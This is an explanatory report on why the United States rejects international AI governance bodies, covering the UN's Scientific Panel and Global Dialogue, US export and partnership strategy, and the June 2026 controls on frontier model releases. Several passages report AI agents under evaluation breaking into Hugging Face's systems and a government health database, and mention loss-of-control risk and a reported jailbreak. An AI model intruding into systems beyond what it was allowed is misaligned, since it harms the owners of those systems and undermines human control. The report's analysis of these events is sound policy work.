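# The United States' rejection of international AI governance bodies and the case for coordination among frontier developers

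## What would an international body for AI do, and which ones exist?

International AI governance is how states jointly manage artificial intelligence, through treaties, standards, scientific assessments, regular talks and, in some proposals, inspections. Most institutions that deal with the most capable systems date from 2023 or later, and governments disagree about how much power any of them should have. In spring 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an authority for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in most fields. They modeled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. They also wanted the leading developers to coordinate with one another. In September 2025 the United States told the UN Security Council that it rejected "centralized control and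 global governance" of AI, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

An international body is any standing organisation that several states have created, whether it only advises or can also inspect and restrict. Centralised control is a much narrower idea, meaning that one such body can bind states or developers. People who argue about "an international body for AI" may mean a committee that writes reports or an inspectorate with the right to enter a data centre, and an argument against the inspectorate may not apply to the committee.

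### Who builds frontier AI, and with what

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Very few exist, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google leading in the United States and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba their nearest foreign rivals. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, reported that American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91 per cent of all these models. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", so these figures probably understate the concentration at the frontier, where almost all leading general-purpose models come from the United States or China.

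Besides data and engineers, these developers mainly need compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, usually counted in arithmetic operations. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to improve its predictions. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations, which would take a few thousand specialised chips months to complete.

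Those chips are physical objects with a short supply chain. A single supplier holds 80 per cent or more of the world market at several steps: ASML in Europe for the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in East Asia for making leading-edge chips, and Nvidia in the United States for designing them. According to the Panel, 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. This makes it attractive to regulate by compute threshold, an amount of compute above which special rules apply to a model or its developer. A finished model is harder to govern because it is a file. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them, and the copies can't be recalled.

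### Why the risks cross borders

More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, most of them in countries that cannot build or audit the systems they depend on. One company's safety decisions therefore affect users, and potential victims of misuse, whose governments had no part in those decisions.

AI agents, which plan and act on their own with software tools, create a more direct route. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries, and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The break-in is rather weak evidence that failures could cross national boundaries, since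 OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies. A clearer case emerged on 23 September 2026, when, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the Australian prime minister told reporters that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics.

Neither episode was a lasting loss of control, which the Panel defines as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The experts did not predict a severe loss of control, but they also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that such systems will stay controllable.

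Many of AI's effects depend on national conditions. In the Panel's July report, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI shows a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. National labour law and schooling can deal with much of this. The case for an international body rests on a smaller set of dangers: attacks on computer systems, help with biological or chemical weapons, and agents that escape their operators' control.

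### What a body could do

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sorts the proposals into four purposes: scientific understanding, common norms and standards, shared benefits, and collective security. Sorting them by how much freedom a state gives up is more useful in a dispute about sovereignty, which is a state's right to make and enforce its own rules on its territory.

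A state gives up the least control when it joins a body that only assesses the science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual example. Its scientists review published research, and governments approve the summaries line by line but remain free to ignore them. A state gives up little more by joining a body that only hosts talks. The UN has convened one such body, the Internet Governance Forum, every year since 2006. Governments, companies and campaigners discuss internet policy there but adopt no binding decisions.

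An international body can begin to shape conduct by setting standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards for aircraft, crews and air traffic. A state that departs from one has to notify ICAO, and other states need not recognise its certificates if they fall below the minimum standard. States comply in large part to keep access to each other's airspace. An AI body would need to be able to withhold something comparable, perhaps access to markets or chips.

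Verification means that outsiders inspect a government or company to check that it is doing what it agreed to do. This requires access that governments and companies guard closely. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this kind of inspection for nuclear material.

A body that can impose binding limits goes further still. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, states accept binding limits on how much of these chemicals they produce and consume. The parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and the change binds even the states that voted against it. Centralised control in the strict sense starts at roughly this level of authority. For AI, the equivalent might be a ceiling on training compute, or a licence that a developer must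 hold before a large training run.

The most ambitious proposals have states build frontier AI together in one laboratory, as European states pool money at CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, for machines that none of them would build alone. It is arguable whether this would be a strong form of governance, since CERN has no authority over physics research elsewhere. A joint AI project would replace national ones only if its members also agreed to stop or limit their own, which would require restrictions and inspections as well.

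A single organisation need not do all of this. The Carnegie researchers thought the search for one had faded by early 2024, and they expected a "regime complex", meaning overlapping bodies with no authority over one another. They acknowledged drawbacks such as gaps, duplicated work, and governments choosing the forum most likely to agree with them. But if they are right, the world could have many international bodies for AI without any centralised control.

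Sorting by power also obscures access, which many governments put first. At the UN, the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and China jointly focus mainly on access to computing power, skills, and a share in making the rules. An institution could provide much of this without restricting any developer.

### The UN's Panel and Dialogue

The UN has so far created only the weaker kinds of international body. In September 2024, an advisory body to the Secretary-General recommended a scientific panel on AI and a recurring policy dialogue. Member states accepted both ideas the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiation over the details. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without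 a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from any one country or employer, and none may be UN staff. The Secretary-General proposes the list after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. They synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in one annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and in shorter thematic briefs when they see fit. The Assembly excluded military AI from their work from the start. This is a large omission for a body concerned with dangerous capabilities, and the Panel interprets the exclusion as covering even the military side of chemical and biological misuse.

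The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the Panel.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, compares the Panel with the IPCC and finds both advantages and drawbacks. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, which would be too slow to be useful for AI, and governments approve its summaries. The Panel reports every year, and no government signs off on the text. The faster schedule leaves less time for review, though, and the thematic briefs get less scrutiny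 than the annual report. The General Assembly did not specify how the Panel should decide its rules of procedure. Oweke also doubts that the Panel is insulated from industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss cooperation and hear the Panel's report, and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. Before the first meeting, Estonia's co-chair Rein Tammsaar said he hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference where states signed the UN Charter, in an announcement from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2026).

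That meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The co-chairs found four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists: AI holds promise if countries weigh the risks and build capacity; divides in computing power and skills persist; human rights and children need protection; and nobody can govern AI alone. Governments could probably agree to all four without changing anything they do.

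The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, has a slightly harder task than the first, because its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas". These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact.

### Whether either can bind a state or a company

The resolution gives neither the Panel nor the Dialogue a right to demand data from a developer, enter a site, issue a rule or penalise anyone. The Assembly "requires" something only of candidates for the Panel, who must disclose conflicts of interest and commit to doing the work. It "requests" the Secretary-General to find candidates and staff, and "encourages" states, companies and foundations to support the two bodies with voluntary contributions. The Assembly may decide at its session beginning in September 2027 whether to continue them.

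The General Assembly could hardly have gone further, because under the UN Charter its resolutions are recommendations to member states, except on internal matters such as the budget. The Security Council is the UN organ that can impose obligations on every member, and on 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom each have a veto there, so the Council could adopt binding rules only if the United States voted for them or abstained. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

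The Panel's lack of power limits its scientific work. Its experts complained in their July report that companies largely design the safety tests of their own models, and that government specialists mainly receive the results developers choose to share. The Panel has the same problem because it has no right of access.

### Earlier steps

The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution devoted to AI, Resolution 78/265 of 21 March 2024, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It passed without a vote and had more than 120 co-sponsors. The Assembly urged states to develop safeguards and to refrain from using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. The resolution created no institution and, like its successor, did not cover military AI. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" also appears in the first topic on the Global Dialogue's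 agenda.

A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science. Bengio chaired that project too. Summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The series has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its declarations are voluntary.

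Binding law exists on a smaller scale. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights binds the states that ratify it. The European Union is a regional exception to the general weakness of international AI governance, because under its AI Act the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market and fine their developers. China has promoted a new AI cooperation organisation of its own since 2025.

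| Function | Example from another field | Who does it for AI, as of December 2026 | Power to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | IPCC | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | None |
| Host talks | Internet Governance Forum | Global Dialogue on AI Governance; the AI summits | None |
| Set standards | ICAO | Technical committees such as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | None, unless a law or contract adopts the standard |
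| Inspect | IAEA | No worldwide body; the European Commission for models on the EU market | Within the EU market only |
| Restrict | Montreal Protocol | No worldwide body; the European Commission for models on the EU market | Within the EU market only |
| Run a joint project | CERN | No worldwide body at the frontier | Not applicable |

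## What did the United States reject, and what did it offer instead?

No worldwide body can bind a state or a company on AI, yet by 2026 the United States opposed even the bodies that only advise or host talks. As recently as March 2024, under President Biden, American diplomats had led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and over the next twenty months American officials went from objecting to particular texts to rejecting "global governance" of AI altogether. They also developed an alternative, in which countries buy American AI and cooperate with Washington through bilateral deals and small partnerships.

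### Paris and the AI Action Plan

The United States' first refusal came at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, where it did not sign a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed the statement, but the United Kingdom did not sign either. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative sector", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

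The White House set out a fuller position on international bodies in its *AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The third of the plan's three pillars, on diplomacy and security, aims to turn the American lead in data centres, chips and models into "an enduring global alliance" while keeping adversaries from "free-riding" on American investment. Its first two headings are exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The next three concern export controls and similar protections, and the last two cover government testing of frontier models for national security risks and investment in biosecurity.

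The plan's objections to international bodies were fairly specific. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* quotes a passage in which the White House supported "likeminded nations working together" on AI. But the White House wrote that too many such efforts had promoted burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A government that objects to what these bodies produce and who influences them can stay and argue, and the plan told federal agencies to do so. The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* reports that agencies were to use the American position in "international diplomatic and standard-setting bodies" to press for approaches to AI governance that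 Washington prefers. Nextgov describes the plan as opposing any AI governance framework from an international body, but that goes further than the passages it quotes and describes a broader refusal that came later.

### The Security Council speech of 24 September 2025

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States when the Security Council debated AI that September. Most accounts quote one sentence of his short speech, but the surrounding sentences affect its meaning.

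Kratsios began by saying that the administration had to make sure AI benefits "all of our fellow citizens" and protects their liberty. After summarising the Action Plan, he turned to war. He said AI would help soldiers and statesmen decide faster, but improper use could erode deterrence, create instability and reinforce systems of political control. He thus conceded that military AI carries international dangers, but he proposed no treaty or outside inspector for national security or commercial systems. American national security uses would meet the standards of privacy, civil liberties and transparency in American law. For commercial systems, he pointed to the standards of the American commercial sector.

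In the automatic transcript that accompanies the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Kratsios totally rejects all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control in global governance of AI". CSIS and the press instead quote him as saying "centralized control *and* global governance". If he said "in", he rejected one way of organising global governance, and a body that only advises might be acceptable, whereas "and" would mean he also rejected global governance itself, including the loose web of overlapping institutions that the Carnegie researchers expected. Speech-recognition software easily confuses the two words, so "and" is probably right. In both versions he objected to international bodies asserting authority, so his rejection does not clearly cover a rule that states agree among themselves with no organisation above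 them.

Kratsios's next lines support that reading. He said that the responsible spread of AI would bring higher productivity and scientific advances, and that achieving this depended on free and dutiful citizens, on sovereign nations, and on statesmen who were prudent and cooperated with one another, rather than on "bureaucratic management". He therefore accepted cooperation between governments, as long as each nation keeps its sovereignty.

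Kratsios justified the rejection by arguing that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes these tools more likely to serve "tyranny and conquest". He seems to regard a central authority as dangerous however well it does its job. The word "broad" leaves room for narrower rules, though he gave no example of one he would accept.

Kratsios was harshest about risk. He called "so-called existential risk", along with social equity and "climate catastrophism", ideological fixations that endanger progress. Existential risk is the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently escape its control. Yoshua Bengio, who has since become co-chair of the UN's scientific Panel, had just told the same meeting that governments should plan for such an outcome even if its probability is small. Kratsios thanked Bengio for the briefing but did not address this point.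 Much of the disagreement over international bodies is about how dangerous AI is, because an institution to manage the danger would have only drawbacks if the danger were imaginary.

Kratsios closed by saying that the United States wanted American AI to become the "global gold standard" and offering to help allies and trade partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American technology, through "dealmaking and diplomacy". He asked every member of the Council to do the same. Taken literally, that request included China and Russia. He did not mention the Panel or the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly had created four weeks earlier and which China's representative had welcomed a few minutes before.

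### Trump's proposal on biological weapons

One day earlier, Trump had made a proposal that was in tension with this rejection. He called on every country to stop developing biological weapons and announced that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans them, by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He hoped that the UN could "play a constructive role", according to CNN's (2025) transcript of the speech. He added that AI could be one of the great things ever but could also be dangerous.

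Under this proposal, AI would help outsiders check biological research, but nobody would inspect AI developers. The convention has no inspectorate, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have set up inspections. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) observes that Trump seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition to verification, but that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. He did not explain what data the system would analyse, who would run it, or whether states would have to open their laboratories.

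A year later, on 24 September 2026, as Trump met the Chinese president Xi Jinping, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, wrote of a "leadership vacuum" on advances in AI, especially where they bear on biological weapons. NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* presents the meeting as a chance to begin filling it. The 2025 proposal is therefore weak evidence of what the administration would do, but it does suggest that Trump had no blanket objection to international checks on a dangerous technology, or to a UN role in them.

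### From "centralized control" to "global governance"

The American position hardened in February 2026. The Assembly had set up the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025 without a vote, which means no government, including the American one, insisted on recording its opposition. On 12 February, the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against.

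The Panel has no power over anyone, so opposition to centralised control does not easily explain this vote. A government might still oppose an advisory body if it expected the body's advice to be used to argue for regulation, or expected the body itself to grow. American officials made versions of both arguments over the following months.

At the fourth AI summit, held in New Delhi on 20 February, Kratsios said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and added that the administration had said so many times. This removed any doubt left by the transcript of his 2025 speech. AFP reported that he also criticised the Global Dialogue by name, before it had even met, saying that it and too many other forums "maintain a general atmosphere of fear". He was pleased that the summit series had changed "AI Safety" to "AI Impact" in its title, which shows that he cared about which subject dominated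 international meetings and did not object to the meetings as such. He argued that talk of safety gives officials an excuse to centralise.

In New Delhi he also tailored the argument to his audience, saying that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. He then stated a principle that the Security Council speech had only implied. Governance has to serve the needs and interests of particular people, and "so it must be local", as quoted in New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). Taken strictly, this principle would rule out common rules even among close allies, but the administration's own partnerships show that it did not apply the principle so strictly.

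In June, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau said at a summit in Washington that "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN or in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, the body that China promotes. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Landau justified this position by saying that companies, not governments, had created frontier AI in the United States.

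Trump himself brought the rejection to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to AFP's *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He compared people who warn that AI will kill everyone with people who warn about global warming, much as Kratsios had a year before. He also announced that the American government would now call all AI "super intelligence", saying the name sounded better and was more accurate. This causes confusion because American officials now use the phrase for any AI, including today's chatbots, while researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that the United States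 described itself as the leader in "frontier superintelligence", but this does not necessarily mean that anyone has built a system far beyond human ability.

Trump did accept that AI "brings challenges", as every major new technology does, but his response was again national. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), the government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice, but Trump would not "stifle growth" of a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

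The Security Council met on frontier AI the next day, in very different circumstances from 2025. Agents built by OpenAI, a leading American company, had broken into outside systems that summer. Several American industry leaders had called for a coordinated slowdown, and leaders of more than 20 countries had just urged binding safety measures. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council, including the United States, that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that international cooperation would be necessary.

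Kratsios held his position, saying that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, as Shang Xuqian and Tan Jingjing (2026) reported for Xinhua in Chinese in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes his warning that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This is the second of the two arguments against weak bodies, that talks may be harmless now but later turn into something stronger. The warning is also slightly more accommodating than the New Delhi speech, because it assumes that dialogue will continue and Kratsios delivered it inside a UN body.

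The core of the American position hardly changed between September 2025 and September 2026. In both years officials treated central authority as the greater danger, left control of AI to national governments, and played down the risk of catastrophe. But their objections grew. In 2025 they rejected efforts by international bodies to assert control, and a year later they also rejected an advisory panel, the tone of a forum with no powers, and the direction in which talks might be heading. The incidents of mid-2026 gave other governments new arguments but did not visibly soften the American position.

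### Selling the American stack

The United States began developing its alternative before the Security Council speech. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to promote the export of "full-stack" AI packages, which include every layer of technology an AI service needs, from chips to finished applications. Two weeks later Kratsios presented the idea in South Korea to ministers from APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025) is the fullest official description of the US offer.

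Each package gives the buyer something close to a complete national AI system. It includes chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services, along with tools for preparing data, AI models, security systems, and applications for uses such as health care, education and farming. American companies propose packages to a programme that the Commerce Department runs with help from the State Department and Kratsios's office, and the programme adapts them to each customer country. For packages it considers a priority, the government can add loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, insurance against political risk, or technical help.

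Kratsios told the ministers they could follow "the European model of fear and overregulation" and fall behind, or "take our offered handshake and make a deal". He said the real revolution would lie more in what people did with AI than in the frontier systems themselves. That helps to explain why the offer contains so little about frontier safety. Nearly all countries will use advanced AI without building it, and the offer is aimed at them.

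In New Delhi he added several programmes:

- The National Champions Initiative would build a partner country's own leading AI companies into its American package.
- A Tech Corps would send technical volunteers to help partner countries use AI in public services.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department, would work on common and secure standards for AI agents.
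- Several American finance agencies and a new World Bank fund had started programmes for AI.

Kratsios justified these by saying that developing countries were falling behind because they lacked finance and technical skill. The Group of 77 says much the same at the UN. The United States is competing with the UN for the support of those governments, and it offers them money and equipment that the UN does not have. It does not offer them a share in making the rules, which they also want.

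American officials use "sovereignty" to mean a state's right to make its own rules when they reject international bodies, but something closer to capability when they sell technology. In New Delhi, Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology for the benefit of a country's people while charting a national course. He called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country because AI depends on too many complex parts, but he thought "strategic autonomy" was achievable.

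A country that buys the American package keeps sovereignty in the first sense, since it retains every legal power it had. It may have little in the second, because its hospitals and ministries come to depend on suppliers that answer to American law. The Action Plan's international pillar both promotes exports and strengthens export controls, so Washington would keep the means to cut a customer off. Kratsios anticipated this worry at the APEC meeting, saying that American respect for property rights and freedom, and even the American fondness for "endless lawsuits", would protect buyers. He also promised support for open-weight models. That is the stronger assurance, because a customer can copy and keep them, but a supplier could still withhold the next model or the chips to run it on.

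### Pax Silica and the Declaration on AI Opportunity

Exports tie each customer to the United States separately, while Pax Silica ties some of the partners together. The State Department launched it in December 2025 as a partnership among friendly countries to secure the supply of minerals, chips and other inputs AI depends on. It is a small-group agreement among chosen states and is not open to all UN members.

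At its second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. IANS reports that Helberg described the declaration's main idea as governments approaching AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than starting from restriction. He contrasted this with "digital sovereignty", the belief that a country should build and control every layer of its technology at home. He proposed replacing it with "innovation sovereignty", measured by a country's ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs. Countries would specialise, trade with trusted partners, and try to create good conditions for their entrepreneurs and researchers. According to Landau, more than 20 countries supported the initiative.

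The partnership is still a form of international governance. The participating governments share an attitude to regulation, coordinate their supply chains and hold summits. The administration objects to governance that is universal or that sits above governments. The partnership is limited as a safety arrangement because China, the only other country near the frontier, is outside it, and because Helberg presented the declaration as a commitment to growth, with no inspections or limits on developers.

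### Cooperation that Washington would still accept

Speaking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on 1 June 2026, Helberg gave the clearest account of what remained open. Helberg said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but that officials were discussing the "potential benefits" of working with other countries on deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and on threats to computer networks and physical infrastructure. Helberg called these "real-world harms that are worthy of coordination", according to Nextgov. The administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

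Helberg distinguishes harms that have already appeared from speculative ones, but by June 2026 that distinction was becoming hard to maintain. A month later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. This was clearly a cybersecurity incident, and also the kind of failure that people who worry about loss of control had predicted. A government willing to coordinate on such incidents as cybersecurity problems would also be dealing with loss of control, even if it didn't use that term.

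The American position on technical standards is also mixed. The administration does not want UN bodies to write global rules for AI, and Nextgov attributes this partly to concern that Russia and China could shape them. Yet the Action Plan sent American officials into standard-setting organisations to argue their case, and in New Delhi Kratsios announced work on standards for AI agents, aimed at an international market. Washington accepts common technical standards provided that it can help write them and that they are not used for political control. It is similarly pragmatic about funding, and Kratsios cited a new fund at the World Bank, itself an international body, as part of the American offer.

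Together, the speeches and votes rule out a worldwide authority that could license, inspect or restrict frontier developers, and a leading role for the UN in setting the rules. They leave room for summits, trade deals, supply-chain partnerships, and agreements between governments on particular dangers, including with rivals. In September 2026, around the time Kratsios was warning the Council against global governance, the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

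## Do the American reasons hold up?

American officials have given six reasons for keeping international bodies away from AI: bureaucracy slows innovation; rules should come from governments that answer to their own citizens; central power over AI invites tyranny; China and other rivals would shape any such body; existential risk is an "ideological fixation"; and safety rules protect large companies while shutting out poorer countries. Most of these reasons can't be tested directly because no worldwide AI inspectorate exists. The closest test came in June 2026, when the United States government began controlling the release of frontier models itself.

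### The controls of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The announcement started the process that led to an executive order on 2 June, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critical account from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" but set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models.

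The administration was divided over how far to go. It had scheduled a signing ceremony in May for an earlier draft and cancelled it hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders. Lawfare reports that one worry was that voluntary review could become mandatory licensing. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. The signed order gives it up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Some in the industry had wanted 14. Trump also included a clause stating that the section did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security points out that he could not have created such a requirement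 by order without a law from Congress to base it on.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a more limited version that Anthropic had released to the public that week. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for all its customers, as Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports.

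In a statement quoted in AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic said the directive did not specify the national security concern. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the directive was apparently triggered by Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks could halt new frontier releases across the industry, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic forced to disable Fable 5 after US directive*. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic for handling the vulnerabilities recklessly and damaging the government's trust. The Commerce Department lifted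 the controls on 30 June after a review, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

OpenAI had meanwhile planned an open launch of its own new model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners, after telling officials who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. It finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

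The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing". That label rests on only two episodes in one month, and the government never formally claimed a power to license. But Anthropic had just lost its main products for more than two weeks, so OpenAI would have been unwise to treat the next request as optional. A year earlier, in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), Kratsios had criticised President Biden's AI order for "weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing", yet his own government now had a stronger form of control with fewer published rules.

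### Innovation

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that AI could not bring a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control", according to AFP's *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. The assumption is that officials take time to approve things, and that an international body would take longer because many governments must agree to any rule change.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that regulators may fix their categories before anyone knows which ones matter. If a law classes all of insurance as "high-risk", it covers both software that decides claims and software that reads scanned forms, although the risks of those two tasks may differ more than the risks of two industries. Such a mistake would be harder to correct in a treaty than in a national law.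 Yet Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that governments must choose between regulation and innovation. When American aviation regulators set clear rules for small drones in 2016, registrations and commercial uses grew rapidly because businesses knew what was legal.

The controls of June 2026 support the same conclusion. Anthropic's models were offline for less than three weeks and GPT-5.6 waited twelve days for clearance, both much shorter than the approval of a drug or an aircraft. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) nevertheless warned that such moves threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. Much of the harm seems to have come from surprise and too little bureaucracy. Transformer called the system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc", since the government had agreed no thresholds in advance and acted after customers had started using the product.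 Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, blamed a lack of preparation. He said officials had been dismissive of the risks and so had not hired the experts they needed, which left an "almost vibes-based system" for approving models.

An advisory body such as the UN's Panel cannot cause delays like these, since it can publish a critical report but has no power to hold up a release. An inspectorate would slow developers down, though how much would depend on whether it checked records while work continued or had to approve the work first. The American objection is strong against a body whose permission is required, and stronger if that body is international rather than national.

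Some people in the industry would reply that slowing down is the purpose. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that in July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of technology companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the American government to start planning a coordinated slowdown. Whether a slowdown is good or bad depends on how dangerous the fastest progress is, and the innovation argument is not enough to determine that.

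### Accountability to citizens

Voters can remove a government whose AI rules they dislike, but not the staff of an international agency. This is a good reason to be careful about handing over the power to make rules, but a poor one for opposing bodies that make none. Steidler, in *Kratsios On AI*, praised Kratsios for telling the Security Council that "there is no way the UN is going to dictate" American policy, but neither the Panel nor the Global Dialogue can dictate anything.

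Stefano Gennarini, a lawyer at the socially conservative advocacy group C-Fam, makes a more sophisticated argument. In *U.S. Accountability at the United Nations* (2026), he told a congressional subcommittee that UN agreements matter even when they do not bind states, because they bind the UN's own officials. The General Assembly adopts more than 350 resolutions a year. These give UN agencies mandates to press legislatures, courts and companies towards common targets, with help from organisations that governments fund. Gennarini compares this with the internal rules of a federal agency, which direct its staff without a vote in Congress. He adds that cutting a state's assessed dues does little to restrain the system, since nearly 70 per cent of the budget comes from other sources.

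With AI, the fear would be that the Panel's findings become targets, the targets become mandates, and UN staff then campaign for them for decades in countries that never agreed to them. This would explain the American vote against the Panel.

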